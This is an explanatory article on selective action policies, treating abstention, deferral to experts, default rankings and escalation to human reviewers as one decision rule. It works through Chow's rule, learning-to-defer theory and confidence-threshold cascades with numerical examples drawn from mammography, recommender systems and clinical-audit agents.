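# Selective action policies: abstention, deferral, fallback and escalation as one class of decisions

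## Four ways of not acting on a prediction

A selective policy is a rule that decides, case by case, whether an automated system acts on its own output or hands the case to a fallback. The output is usually a prediction, a best guess at an unknown fact such as whether a scan shows a tumour or which film a subscriber will want next. The fallback is whatever happens to the case when the system does not act on its output. Most machine learning models have no selective policy. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) notes that they return a prediction for every input, even when it is likely to be wrong.

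Abstention, the simplest fallback, means giving no answer, without assuming that anyone else will decide the case. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes a system that checks scientific claims against published evidence. A language model breaks each claim into the conditions it depends on, a second model compares each condition with the evidence sentences, and fixed rules turn the comparisons into a verdict. If the margin between support and contradiction is small for every critical condition, the system returns no verdict, because a wrong conclusion in science can do more harm than a missing one.

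A hospital can't leave a scan unread, so there the natural fallback is deferral: a human expert, or another model, decides the case instead. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated this on mammograms from the German national screening programme. On scans from two sites that had played no part in training, the AI alone caught 84.6% of the cancers and correctly cleared 91.3% of the healthy women. A single radiologist managed 87.2% and 93.4%. Yet when the AI kept only the scans on which it was confident and the radiologist's decision stood for the rest, the pair beat the radiologist by 2.6 percentage points on cancers caught and 1.0 on healthy women cleared. A model that is worse than the doctor overall can still improve the result, provided it is better on the cases it keeps. (The simulation replayed old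 decisions, and its data held only cancers that screening had found at the time, so it can't show what the arrangement would do for cancers that both human readers missed.)

A prospective trial in Spain, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), tested a similar division of labour on 31,301 women. The AI gave each exam a risk score from one to ten. Exams scoring one to seven, about 70% of them, were classed as normal without a radiologist reading them, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per thousand women. The rate at which women were recalled for further tests also rose, by 14.8%, which was too much to pass the trial's test of noninferiority. Because the radiologists had AI support on the exams they read,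 neither increase can be attributed solely to letting the AI clear low-risk exams.

A recommender can fall back on a default ranking, which is the order it shows when it makes no special intervention. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives a popularity ranking as one example of a safe default. Suppose a new subscriber to a film service has rated two films. The service could personalise her page on that thin evidence, or it could keep its default popularity list. If it keeps the list, she still gets a full page of films and may never notice that it was not personalised.

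Finally, escalation sends pending or finished work to a reviewer who can approve, correct or take it over. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu et al., 2026) studies agents (systems built on language models that carry out tasks in many steps, using tools) that audit hospital records. One audit question is whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent must establish the patient's baseline creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function), find the time of the scan, follow the later creatinine values, check for chronic dialysis and apply the clinical standard. It then files a verdict with its evidence and a stated confidence, and the policy either accepts the finished audit or sends it to a clinician.

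### Confidence, coverage and selective accuracy

All of these policies need a signal, which is usually confidence, a score that is supposed to rise with the chance that the system's output is right. This score may be a classifier's estimated probability, the margin between support and contradiction in the claim checker, or a number that an agent writes at the end of its report. The selector is the part of the policy that decides between acting and the fallback. With the simplest selector, the system acts whenever its confidence is at least as high as a fixed number, the threshold.

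Two quantities describe how such a policy behaves. Coverage is the share of cases on which the system acts, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those cases. Many papers report selective risk in place of selective accuracy. That is the average loss on the cases where the system acts, and if every error counts as 1 it is simply the error rate there. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, write the selector as a function g(x), equal to 1 when the classifier f answers and 0 when it does not (they also allow values in between, for a selector that tosses a weighted coin). Then

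coverage = E[g(X)], and selective risk = E[loss(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / E[g(X)],

where E is the average over all cases and Y is the true answer. A case with g(x) = 0 drops out of the top and the bottom of the fraction alike. Selective risk is therefore silent about what became of the cases that the system passed over.

Ten invented cases make this concrete. A classifier answers them with confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.86, 0.82, 0.74, 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, and it is wrong on two, the ones at 0.74 and 0.61. Raising the threshold step by step gives:

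| Threshold | Cases answered | Right | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 8 | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 9 | 7 | 90% | 78% | 22% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 6 | 70% | 86% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 6 | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 4 | 4 | 40% | 100% | 0% |

Raising the threshold never increases coverage. It usually increases selective accuracy, but the first step here lowers it slightly because the least confident answer was correct. The last step drops two correct answers without improving selective accuracy.

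### Chow's rule

The oldest answer to the question of where to put the threshold comes from C. K. Chow, who worked on machine recognition of characters and published the theory in 1957 and 1970. Chow put a price on abstaining. Let an error cost 1, a correct answer cost nothing, and an abstention cost d. If the system's best answer has probability p of being right, then answering costs 1 − p on average, and abstaining costs d for certain. Answering is the cheaper option, or at least no dearer, exactly when

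1 − p ≤ d, that is, when p ≥ 1 − d.

With d = 0.2, so that five abstentions are as bad as one error, the system should answer only when it has at least an 80% chance of being right. (At exactly 80% the two options cost the same and either will do.)

For a yes-or-no question, the rule has two cut-offs. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with the same penalty for abstaining, in which the system answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" when it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so an estimate can be quite far off without changing the decision, as long as it falls on the correct side of the cut-off. The more probable answer always has at least an even chance of being right, so the system never abstains on such questions if the penalty for abstaining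 is above 0.5.

Suppose the confidences in the ten-case example are true probabilities. At d = 0.2, the rule answers the six cases with confidence 0.82 or higher. Those six contribute 0.51 expected errors and the four abstentions add 0.80, for an expected loss of 1.31. Answering all ten cases would give an expected loss of 1.94, and answering none would give a loss of 2.00. Thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9 give 1.37 and 1.39, so misplacing the threshold slightly adds little to the loss here.

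The value of d is a ceiling on the risk of each single answer, not a target for the error rate. The average risk is lower, at 8.5% over the six answered cases. The first refusals are the most effective. Each refusal carries the same penalty of 0.2, but refusing the case at 0.55 removes 0.45 of an expected error, while refusing the one at 0.82 would remove only 0.18. Chow derived the general relation between error rate and rejection rate in 1970, and *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) concludes from it that rejection reduces errors most effectively at first, and less so as the desired error rate falls.

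The argument also holds when some errors are worse than others. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) sets out a more general form, in which the system abstains whenever the expected loss from its answer is at least the loss assigned to abstaining, so a missed cancer can count for more than a false alarm. But Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, and El-Yaniv and Wiener cite an argument by Fumera and colleagues, from 2000, that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities are estimated with errors.

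### Fixing the risk or the coverage instead

Chow's rule also requires someone to set the penalty for rejecting, which is often the hard part. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) points out that the penalties for an error and a rejection may be in different physical units, such as missed tumours and minutes of a radiologist's time. Abdaljalil and colleagues set the penalty for abstaining to zero in their claim checker. With d = 0, Chow's rule lets a system answer only when it is certain, which for most scientific claims means never. Their system still answers because it must also meet a separate coverage requirement.

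Selective classification, El-Yaniv and Wiener's name for classification with a reject option, takes that approach. They study the whole risk-coverage trade-off without fixing a penalty for abstaining: for each level of coverage, they look for the lowest selective risk that any selector can reach. A user can then pick a point on that curve in two ways, both of which they credit to a 2005 paper by Pietraszek. One is to cap the risk, at 2% errors for instance, and answer as many cases as the cap allows. The other is to set a minimum coverage and minimize the risk. A minimum coverage suits a clinic whose radiologists have time for only 40 of every 100 scans, since the machine must handle the other 60.

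Franc and colleagues proved that all three versions of the problem lead to the same kind of rule when the probabilities are known. The system answers when the expected loss is below a threshold, refuses when it is above, and may have to toss a weighted coin when the two are equal. The versions differ in how the threshold is set. With a fixed penalty for refusing, the threshold equals the penalty, whatever cases come in. With a cap or a minimum, it depends on the whole mix of cases. If next month's scans are harder, a system with a fixed coverage of 60% will have to decide scans that it would have sent to the radiologist under a fixed penalty.

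A cap on risk limits the average chance of error over the cases answered, so it can let through a case whose own risk is well above the cap. In the ten cases, the average chance of error is about 14% over the eight most confident and 17% over the nine most confident. A cap of 15% therefore lets the classifier answer eight, including one with a 33% chance of being wrong, because the easier cases bring the average down. With a penalty of 0.2 for each refusal instead of a cap, the classifier would have refused that case. If the case belongs to a patient, the patient may well prefer the penalty.

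The strictest point on the curve allows no errors at all. El-Yaniv and Wiener analysed this case for problems without noise, where some classifier in the set under consideration is always right. Their strategy is to keep every classifier that fits the training data perfectly and to answer only where all of them agree. It is optimal for this purpose and doesn't use a confidence threshold. With a finite set of classifiers, the share of refused cases shrinks towards zero as training data accumulate. But with linear classifiers, some distributions of cases force any selector that guarantees zero error to refuse everything.

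### Separate literatures

Most research on abstention followed Chow in treating rejection as the end of the matter. It represented what happened to the case afterwards as a constant in a formula, or left it out. Researchers did get steadily better at explaining why a system should refuse. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), for example, distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where the case lies in a region where the correct label is unclear, from novelty rejection, where the training data held little or nothing like the case.

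Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that somebody usually has to decide a rejected case anyway, and that this decision-maker is better at some cases than others. In their example, a model detects melanoma and can pass a patient to a doctor. The model is poor at spotting melanomas without pigment, so a rule that looks only at the model's confidence would pass those patients on. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues called this approach "learning to defer", and replaced the constant penalty for a rejection with the decision-maker's actual loss on each case. The older problem is the special case in which that loss is always the same.

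Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, strengthened the statistical basis for learning to defer, with chest X-rays as one motivating application. Their method needs a record of the expert's decisions on past cases, which an abstention rule does not need. The expert in this literature is usually human, and researchers have given less attention to automatic fallbacks that run all the time.

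Doku notes that most work on selective classification takes abstention to mean "do not answer", whereas a ranking system can fall back on its default list. Doku also treats abstention and deferral as members of a broader class of selective policies. However, the theorem's central measure is selective accuracy, which counts only the cases where the system intervened. This measure doesn't reflect the quality of the default list unless "accurate" is defined as "better than the default list".

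The idea of escalation came to this subject from the testing of AI agents, where benchmarks had mostly measured how well an agent works on its own. Chatrath and colleagues set a reliability target for the agent and its human reviewers together, then look for the cheapest review policy that meets it.

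## The common structure: acting compared with a fallback

The argument for treating abstention, deferral, default rankings and escalation as one kind of decision has three premises.

1. Each practice divides cases into those on which the system acts and those that go to a fallback.
2. On every case, the fallback has an expected value and a cost.
3. The measure of a policy is its result over all cases, including the ones that the system handed over.

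If these hold, a single formula gives the value of any such policy and a single rule maximises it. Let u_act(x) be the expected value of acting on case x, u_fallback(x) the expected value of the fallback on the same case, and cost(x) whatever the fallback uses up in fees, time or delay, all on one scale. Let s(x) be 1 when the system acts and 0 when it hands the case over. Then

system value = average of [ s(x)·u_act(x) + (1 − s(x))·(u_fallback(x) − cost(x)) ].

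Collecting the terms that contain s(x) gives

system value = average of [ u_fallback(x) − cost(x) ] + average of [ s(x)·A(x) ],

where A(x) = u_act(x) − u_fallback(x) + cost(x).

The first average is the result of handing over every case, so the selector does not affect it. The second adds A(x), the advantage of acting, for each case on which the system acts. The best selector therefore acts when A(x) is positive and hands over when it is negative, and at zero either choice is equally good. The cost enters with a plus sign because acting avoids it. The derivation assumes that a decision on one case does not change the values on the others. This assumption fails when, for instance, a reviewer has limited time.

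### One inequality, many versions

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this rule to LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to put appointments in the calendar. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Horvitz gave a utility to each of four outcomes (the program steps in or stays quiet, and the user wanted help or didn't) and had the program step in only when that had the higher expected utility. Suppose stepping in is worth 1 if the user wants help and 0.3 if not, while staying quiet is worth 0.5 if she wants help, since she can still open the calendar herself, and 1 if she doesn't. The program should then step in when the probability that she wants help is above about 0.58. Even though the fallback here is to do nothing, its value varies from message to message.

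Research on deferral arrived at the same comparison. Mozannar and Sontag proved that, when only errors count, the best policy defers if the expert is at least as likely to be right on the case as the classifier's best guess. They also allow for a fee that varies by case. In *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021), the optimal policy defers when the model's loss on a case exceeds the human's by more than a threshold. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) considers numerical predictions, where consulting an expert is worthwhile if it is expected to reduce squared error by more than the fee.

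In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) derives a rule for when an AI agent should pass its work to a stronger model. Let b be the agent's chance of being right, q the stronger model's, L the loss from a wrong answer and γ the price of escalating. Once the agent has finished its work, the expected loss is γ + (1 − q)·L if it escalates and (1 − b)·L if it answers, so escalating is better when b < q − γ/L.

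The table applies the general formula to all four practices. A good result scores 1 and a bad one scores 0, so u_act(x) is p(x), the chance that the system's own output is good.

| Practice | Value of the fallback on case x | Cost of the fallback | Act when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | v, a fixed value for giving no answer | none beyond what v includes | p(x) > v |
| Deferral | r(x), the chance that the expert is right | c(x), the expert's fee or time | p(x) > r(x) − c(x) |
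| Default ranking | m(x), the chance that the default list serves the user | close to zero, since the list already exists | p(x) > m(x) |
| Escalation | q(x), the chance that the work is right after review | c(x), the reviewer's time and the delay | p(x) > q(x) − c(x) |

The first row is Chow's rule, with v equal to 1 − d.

Suppose a system has a 0.8 chance of being right on a particular case. If giving no answer is worth 0.6, the advantage of acting is 0.2 and the system should answer. Against a default that succeeds 0.7 of the time, the advantage is 0.1, so acting is still better. Against a reviewer who is right 0.9 of the time and costs 0.05, the advantage is 0.8 − (0.9 − 0.05) = −0.05, so the system should hand the case over. The system's confidence is 0.8 in all three comparisons, but the break-even points are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.85, so a team that tuned its threshold against one fallback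 would have to tune it again after switching to another.

The decision about the reviewer is also close. Acting would be better if a review cost more than 0.10, or if this reviewer's accuracy on cases of this kind were below 0.85. An average accuracy of 0.9 doesn't rule out the second possibility, because the reviewer may do much worse on the cases the system finds hard.

A model given this one-line rule in words may not follow it. *Lost in the Fallback* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models built to pick one option from a fixed list. Each model received the estimated quality of a fast answer and a slow one, the extra cost of the slow one, and the instruction to defer only if the slow answer was better after subtracting the weighted cost. Each request came in two versions, with different weights on cost that switched the correct choice. No model got both versions of any request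 right, and two always chose the fast answer. When the models were given the results of the subtraction, two made no mistakes, but another still got fewer than half of the pairs right. It seems safer to compute the advantage in ordinary code.

### More than two options

Many systems have more than one way of not acting. LookOut, for example, could also ask the user what she wanted. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (Peale, Devic and colleagues, 2026) gives a policy three actions. It can predict with a cheap model and incur that model's expected loss, route the case to a stronger source and incur that source's loss plus a fee, or abstain for a fixed penalty. The best policy picks the action with the lowest total loss in each case, counting fees and penalties. This still fits the two-way formula if u_fallback(x) − cost(x) is the value of the best available fallback. In the worked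 case, with all three fallbacks available, the selector would compare 0.8 for acting with 0.85 for the reviewer. But the selector must then also choose among the fallbacks, and the advantage of acting doesn't show which one is best.

A system can also hand over only part of a decision. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* separates asking an expert from adopting the expert's answer, which the system can correct first. The value of this fallback depends on the corrected answer, which may be better than both the expert's answer and the system's own.

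Timing is harder to fit into the two-way comparison, because an agent partway through a task can also work a little longer before deciding. Shaikh shows that this option has a value of its own. Suppose that, in the worked case, one more step of reasoning reduces the payoff by 0.01 and will move the agent's chance of success to 0.98 (with probability 0.625) or to 0.5 (with probability 0.375). The average chance is still 0.8, but the agent can now answer in the good case and escalate in the bad one, for an expected value of 0.625 × 0.98 + 0.375 × 0.85 − 0.01, or about 0.92. That is higher than the value of answering at once (0.8) or escalating at once (0.85). The formula still applies if u_act(x) means the value of continuing with the option to escalate later, but that value is much harder to estimate than the chance that a finished answer is right. Under the simplifying assumption that successive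 signals are independent given the outcome, Shaikh proves that the best policy is still a threshold on the agent's chance of success, though the threshold changes from step to step.

What counts as acting also needs careful definition. In the hospital audits that Chatrath and colleagues study, "indeterminate" can be the correct verdict, because the record doesn't settle the question. An agent that returns it has finished its task, and the selective policy covers only the separate decision of whether to accept that verdict or send it to a clinician. Ranking raises a similar difficulty, since Doku notes that a system may intervene on only some of the items in a list. Each position could be treated as a case, but moving one film up pushes another down, so the values of the cases are no longer independent.

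### What a fallback is worth

The value of abstaining can vary from case to case. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025) study rules that decide who should get a treatment. They value an abstention at the average result of treating and not treating, plus a small bonus. The better option exceeds that average by half the difference between the two, so the advantage of acting is half the difference minus the bonus. With a bonus of 0.05, the rule should choose only where one option beats the other by more than 0.10. This cut-off is the same for every patient, although the value of abstaining varies.

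The same work formally links abstention to a default. Patients can't be left without a decision, so one of the algorithms replaces every abstention with the decision of an existing baseline policy. The bonus for abstaining then disappears, and the advantage of acting becomes the expected result of the new choice minus that of the baseline's choice, which is zero wherever the two agree. A rule that abstained sensibly to earn the bonus may therefore do no better than the baseline once the baseline decides those cases. To guard against this, Sawarni and colleagues test the combined policy on fresh data and adopt it only if they are confident that it beats the baseline. In more than 2,000 simulated runs, their method kept the rate of false adoptions at or below 5%. With 500 samples or fewer, a simpler method that never abstains did better; with 1,000 or more, theirs improved on the baseline most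 often and by the widest margin.

A default can be very valuable. *Diagnosing LLM-based Rerankers in Cold-Start Recommender Systems* (2026) compares a popularity list with a personalised ranking for film viewers about whom the system knew little. The hit rate, or how often a relevant film appears in the top ten, was 0.268 for the popularity list and 0.008 for the personalised ranking. A designer who valued the default at zero would use the personalised ranking whenever it had any chance of success, and would lose most of the popularity list's hits. The study warns against dropping personalisation altogether. The hit rates are averages, so the personalised ranking may still be better for some viewers.

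With people, the trouble is that the act of handing over can change what they do. Simulations usually take a doctor's old, unaided decisions as the value of deferring, and the German mammogram simulation did so too. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption on 259 clinicians, who decided how to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Working alone, the clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time. When they saw wrong AI predictions, this fell to 50%. A second group saw a message that the model deferred to them in place of the wrong predictions, and their accuracy partly recovered. But they withheld needed treatments significantly more often than clinicians working without AI. Perhaps they took the model's silence as a hint that the condition was absent, although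 each had confirmed beforehand that it might or might not be. (The three cases without AI always came first in the survey, so practice or fatigue may account for part of the difference from working alone.)

An earlier experiment, reported in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), found an effect in the other direction. People classifying images that a model had deferred to them were right 60.4% of the time when they knew about the deferral and 57.4% when they didn't, possibly because knowing made them concentrate harder. So replaying old decisions could bias the estimate either way. The premise still holds if u_fallback(x) means the result people reach when they know the machine has deferred the case to them, but measuring that result requires observing them under those conditions.

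### Counting every case

Chatrath and colleagues point out that a deferral rate gives no information about what happens to the deferred cases. Imagine two clinics that run the same model with the same coverage (it decides 60% of the scans) and the same selective accuracy (it is right on 95% of those). Radiologists decide the remaining scans. If they are right on 90% of them in one clinic and 70% in the other, overall accuracy is 93% in the first and 85% in the second.

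Still, judging a policy by its average result is a choice of aim, and some reasonable aims don't fit. A cap on the error rate among the machine's own decisions is one. Fairness between groups is another. Madras and colleagues wanted false positive and false negative rates to be equal across groups, and no single case has a value by that standard, since the harm from one more error depends on how many errors each group already has. They added a fairness term to their objective and acknowledged that their equivalence proof doesn't cover it. (In their experiments, the two objectives gave nearly the same results even so.)

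### The equivalence theorem

That proof is the firmest result behind the common view. It shows that abstention is deferral to a decision-maker whose loss is the same on every case. Let g_i be the model's score on case i and h_i the decision-maker's score, with higher scores better, and let s_i be 1 when the model acts. (Madras and colleagues use s the other way round and minimise the negative of these sums, so the constants that they call penalties work as values.)

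Under abstention, every pass earns a fixed amount R, and the total to maximise is

sum of [ s_i·g_i + (1 − s_i)·R ].

Under deferral, a pass earns the decision-maker's score plus a fixed adjustment D, which is negative if deferring carries a fee:

sum of [ s_i·g_i + (1 − s_i)·(h_i + D) ].

The two lines differ only in that the second has h_i + D where the first has R. If the decision-maker scores the same number, α, on every case, then h_i + D becomes α + D, which equals R when D = R − α. The totals are then equal term by term for any model and any selector, so the same policies are best for both.

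In the units of the worked case, deferring to an infallible expert who charges 0.4 is equivalent to an abstention worth 0.6. Deferring to a free expert who is right 60% of the time is worth the same on average, provided the expert's mistakes follow no pattern that the selector could detect. If the selector can recognise cases on which the expert is more accurate, R must vary from case to case.

Madras and colleagues also measured the loss from using a fixed R in that situation. They trained a model to predict whether defendants would reoffend while on bail. They also simulated a decision-maker who had extra information, but flipped 30% of its decisions about younger defendants. The decision-maker was less accurate overall than the model. A model that accounted for the decision-maker's weakness deferred on more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones. At every rate of deferral,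 it made the combined system more accurate than a model trained with a fixed R did. The best combinations were more accurate than either the model or the decision-maker alone. The size of the gain is weak evidence about real judges, because the decision-maker was a trained network with added noise.

Researchers disagree about whether deferral is a kind of abstention or the reverse. Mozannar and Sontag, like Madras and colleagues, treat abstention as the special case of deferral in which the penalty is constant. *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) calls deferral a special case of general abstention. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, because abstention includes deferral if the penalty for abstaining can vary from case to case, but is itself a kind of deferral if that penalty is fixed.

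The theorem's algebra would allow a default ranking, although the theorem doesn't mention one. Madras and colleagues require only that the decision-maker be a fixed function of the case and any extra information it has, and they expressly allow it to be another company's software. A popularity list meets that description as long as the system either shows or replaces the whole list. Escalation fits less well because a reviewer starts from the agent's finished work, so the result depends on what the agent wrote, whereas the decision-maker in the theorem never sees the model's answer. Improving the agent could make the reviewer better, by leaving less to correct, or worse, by giving more reason to approve without reading. The general formula can still describe escalation, with q(x) as the chance of a correct result after review, but anyone who changes the agent has to measure q(x) again.

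### Who holds the unified view

Doku comes closest to stating the common structure for all four practices. In a review of earlier work, Doku writes that abstention decisions are "part of a broader class of selective action policies", and elsewhere lists default rankings, manual review and escalation as possible responses to low confidence. Doku makes the remark in passing and gives no common formula or proof. But Doku adds on the same page that deferral usually hands a case to a human whose performance the researchers model explicitly, while a ranking system often falls back on an automatic default, and that this difference "changes both the theory and the diagnostics".

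Others make stronger claims about fewer practices. Peale and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first method to handle abstention and routing in a unified way with corresponding guarantees. Their main results assume that the stronger source knows the true probabilities, so they don't cover a doctor who is worse than the model on some patients. Sawarni and colleagues define abstaining as deferring "to a safe default or an expert", so their term covers abstention, deferral and fallback. Chatrath and colleagues describe selective prediction and learning to defer as the conceptual foundation for their work on escalation.

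Doku's qualification is compatible with the common rule. The advantage of acting is defined the same way whatever the fallback is, but a hospital must measure how often its radiologists err on the scans they receive, and a film service must measure how well its popularity list does with the subscribers who would see it. Doku's theorem, which concerns only selective accuracy, requires neither figure.

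## When low confidence is a good reason to hand a case over

A confidence threshold depends only on p(x), the system's chance of being right, but the advantage of acting, p(x) − q(x) + c, also depends on q(x), the fallback's chance of being right, and c, the fallback's cost.

Suppose, to add invented numbers to the melanoma example of Madras and colleagues, that a rare type makes up 20% of cases. On the rare type, the model is right 60% of the time and the doctor 50%. On the common type, the model is right 80% of the time and the doctor 95%. A correct decision is worth 1, and a referral subtracts 0.05. The advantage of acting over referring is then 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.15 on the rare type and 0.8 − 0.95 + 0.05 = −0.10 on the common type. The model should therefore keep the rare cases, where it is least confident, and refer the common ones.

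| Policy | Share referred | Selective accuracy of the model | System value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer nobody | 0% | 76% | 0.76 |
| Refer the rare type (low confidence) | 20% | 80% | 0.73 |
| Refer the common type (high confidence) | 80% | 60% | 0.84 |
| Refer everybody | 100% | none | 0.81 |

A confidence threshold can produce every policy in the table except the best one. The most it can achieve is 0.81, by referring every patient and not using the model. If the doctor has time for only a fifth of the patients, she gets the rare type under the threshold, and the result is worse than with no referrals. Referring a fifth of the patients at random would give 0.77, and choosing that fifth from the common type would give 0.78. Selective accuracy is misleading throughout, rising to 80% under the policy with the lowest value and falling to 60% under the policy with the highest.

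### When the two orders agree

Even so, confidence thresholds often work very well. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) set out to explain why. They studied cascades, in which a small model processes every case first and can pass it on to a larger one. They judged each rule by its deferral curve, which plots the cascade's accuracy against the deferral rate (the share of cases passed on).

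Their main lemma compares two ways of ranking cases. Suppose that for any two cases x and x′,

p(x) ≤ p(x′) exactly when p(x) − q(x) ≤ p(x′) − q(x′).

If p(x) and p(x) − q(x) rank cases in the same order, a threshold on p(x) has the same deferral curve as the best possible rule. At a deferral rate of 30%, the confidence rule defers the 30% of cases with the lowest p(x), and the best rule defers the 30% with the lowest p(x) − q(x). These are the same cases when the orders agree, and the same holds at every other rate. A fixed fee does not change the order because it adds the same amount to every case.

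The easy case is a fallback with the same chance, k, of being right on every input. The advantage of acting is then p(x) − k + c, which differs from the confidence p(x) only by a constant, so both rank inputs in the same order. The system should act when p(x) is above k − c. With k = 1, this is Chow's rule. Jitkrittum and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, pairing a tiny network with a large and very accurate one, and found the confidence threshold competitive with more elaborate rules.

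Handing over the model's hardest cases first can also be right when the fallback's accuracy varies. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time on hard cases and 90% on easy ones, while a doctor is right 80% of the time on the same hard cases and 95% on the easy ones. Then p(x) − q(x) is −0.20 on the hard cases and −0.05 on the easy ones, so the hard cases should still go first. This order is wrong only if the fallback's accuracy drops by more than the model's between one case and another. This happens in the melanoma example, where the model's accuracy drops by 20 points from the common type to the rare one and the doctor's drops by 45.

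Jitkrittum and colleagues add in passing that the threshold is optimal *only* if the two orders agree, but they prove only that it is optimal when they do agree. Taken literally, the added claim is false. Suppose the larger model is exactly ten percentage points more accurate than the smaller one on every case. Then p(x) − q(x) is −0.10 everywhere and ranks no case above any other, while p(x) may rank them all. The orders differ, but a confidence threshold is as good as any other rule because it makes no difference which cases the system passes on.

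A confidence threshold gives the best curve of accuracy against deferral rate if and only if the advantage of keeping a case depends only on confidence and never falls as confidence rises, ignoring cases with zero probability. If the advantage fell somewhere, then at some threshold a group of cases passed on would have a higher advantage than a group kept, and swapping equal numbers from each would improve accuracy at the same deferral rate. If cases with equal confidence had different advantages, no confidence threshold could separate them.

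Most users don't need the best curve at every rate. With a single fixed fee, the threshold only has to separate cases with a positive advantage from those with a negative one, and the order within each group doesn't matter. A wrong decision loses exactly the size of the advantage on that case, so mistakes near the break-even point lose little.

### Specialists, noisy labels and shifted data

Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations in which the orders differ. The first is when the fallback is a specialist, like the melanoma doctor. To test it, they trained a small general model on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained the larger model on every picture from the 119 dog classes but only a fraction of the others. When that fraction was 100%, so the larger model was also a generalist, taking its confidence into account brought little gain over a plain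 threshold. At 4% and 2%, the gain was significant. The plain threshold sent difficult pictures of all kinds to the dog specialist, including kinds it had hardly been trained on.

Comparing the two models' confidences doesn't fully solve the problem. A version of the specialist trained only on dogs was often highly confident about pictures that contained no dog, so the comparison could still send the specialist those pictures. Comparing confidences also requires running the larger model on every case, which a cascade is meant to avoid.

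Noisy labels cause a different kind of waste. If the recorded answers for some classes are random, both models do no better than chance on them. With 100 classes, p(x) and q(x) are both about 0.01, so with a fee of 0.05 the advantage of acting is 0.05. These cases have the lowest confidence, so a threshold passes them on first, which incurs the fee without improving accuracy. In the experiment, the team gave random labels to the training images of 0, 10 or 25 classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With noisy labels, rules that took account of the second model were more accurate than the threshold over a large range of deferral rates. The same happened on a set of ImageNet pictures with 60% noisy labels.

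The third situation is distribution shift, where the cases in use differ from those in training. The lemma is about the true chance of being right, but a real system has only an estimate, which may be reasonable on the training data and poor on new data. In this experiment, some CIFAR-100 classes had their training images cut from 500 to 50, while the test set had equal numbers from every class. With no classes cut, alternatives to the confidence threshold gained little or nothing over it. The gains were clearer with 50 classes cut, and clearer still with 75. The larger network did better on the rare classes, so those cases were worth passing on even when the smaller network was confident about them.

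Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, repeated all three kinds of test on CIFAR-100 and on two sets of medical images, one of colon tissue and one of skin lesions. For the skin images, they trained a specialist on all the melanomas and ordinary moles but only a fifth of the other lesions. The deferral rules performed about equally well on clean data, but the confidence threshold did extremely badly when the skin specialist was the fallback.

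Both sets of experiments use models as the fallback and damage the data on purpose, so they show that the failures can happen but not how common they are. Soen and colleagues also trained their deferral rules on clean images, even where the models themselves had learned from damaged ones. A confidence threshold doesn't need clean images, and a hospital that can't collect them should expect a smaller improvement from replacing its threshold with a deferral rule.

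### Predicting the difference

The remedy that Jitkrittum and colleagues propose leaves both models as they are and trains a third, very small one to predict the difference between them. For each case in a held-out set, they run both models and record a target z:

- z = 1 if only the larger model is right,
- z = −1 if only the smaller model is right,
- z = 0 if both are right or both are wrong.

The average of z over cases of the same kind is q(x) − p(x), so a model that predicts z with the least squared error estimates the quantity the best rule needs. The system refers a case when the prediction exceeds the fee. In the melanoma example, z would average −0.10 on the rare type and 0.15 on the common one. With a fee of 0.05, the system would refer only the common type.

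In use, the small model takes as input only the smaller classifier's output: its ten highest probabilities, how spread out the probabilities are, and which class came top. The top class is often informative enough. If it is a breed of dog, the picture should probably go to the dog specialist, even when the classifier gives several breeds similar probabilities. In the dog experiment, rules of this kind gained most at low deferral rates, where a wasted referral uses up a large share of the few allowed.

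Such a rule's accuracy falls short of the best possible rule's by at most twice the typical (root-mean-square) error of the predicted difference. That error can be large. When the dog specialist had seen 8% of the other pictures, its mistakes were harder to predict, and the rule trained on z fitted its training data closely but failed on new pictures, even though the small model had only two hidden layers, of 64 and 16 units. In Soen and colleagues' tests, the same rule failed badly with a specialist on colon tissue but beat their own method with the specialist on skin lesions.

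Sometimes the smaller model's output doesn't help predict where the larger model will make errors. The best available prediction of q(x) is then its average, and the rule reduces to a confidence threshold. It therefore seems sensible to keep the plain threshold as a baseline and adopt a learned rule only if it does better on new cases.

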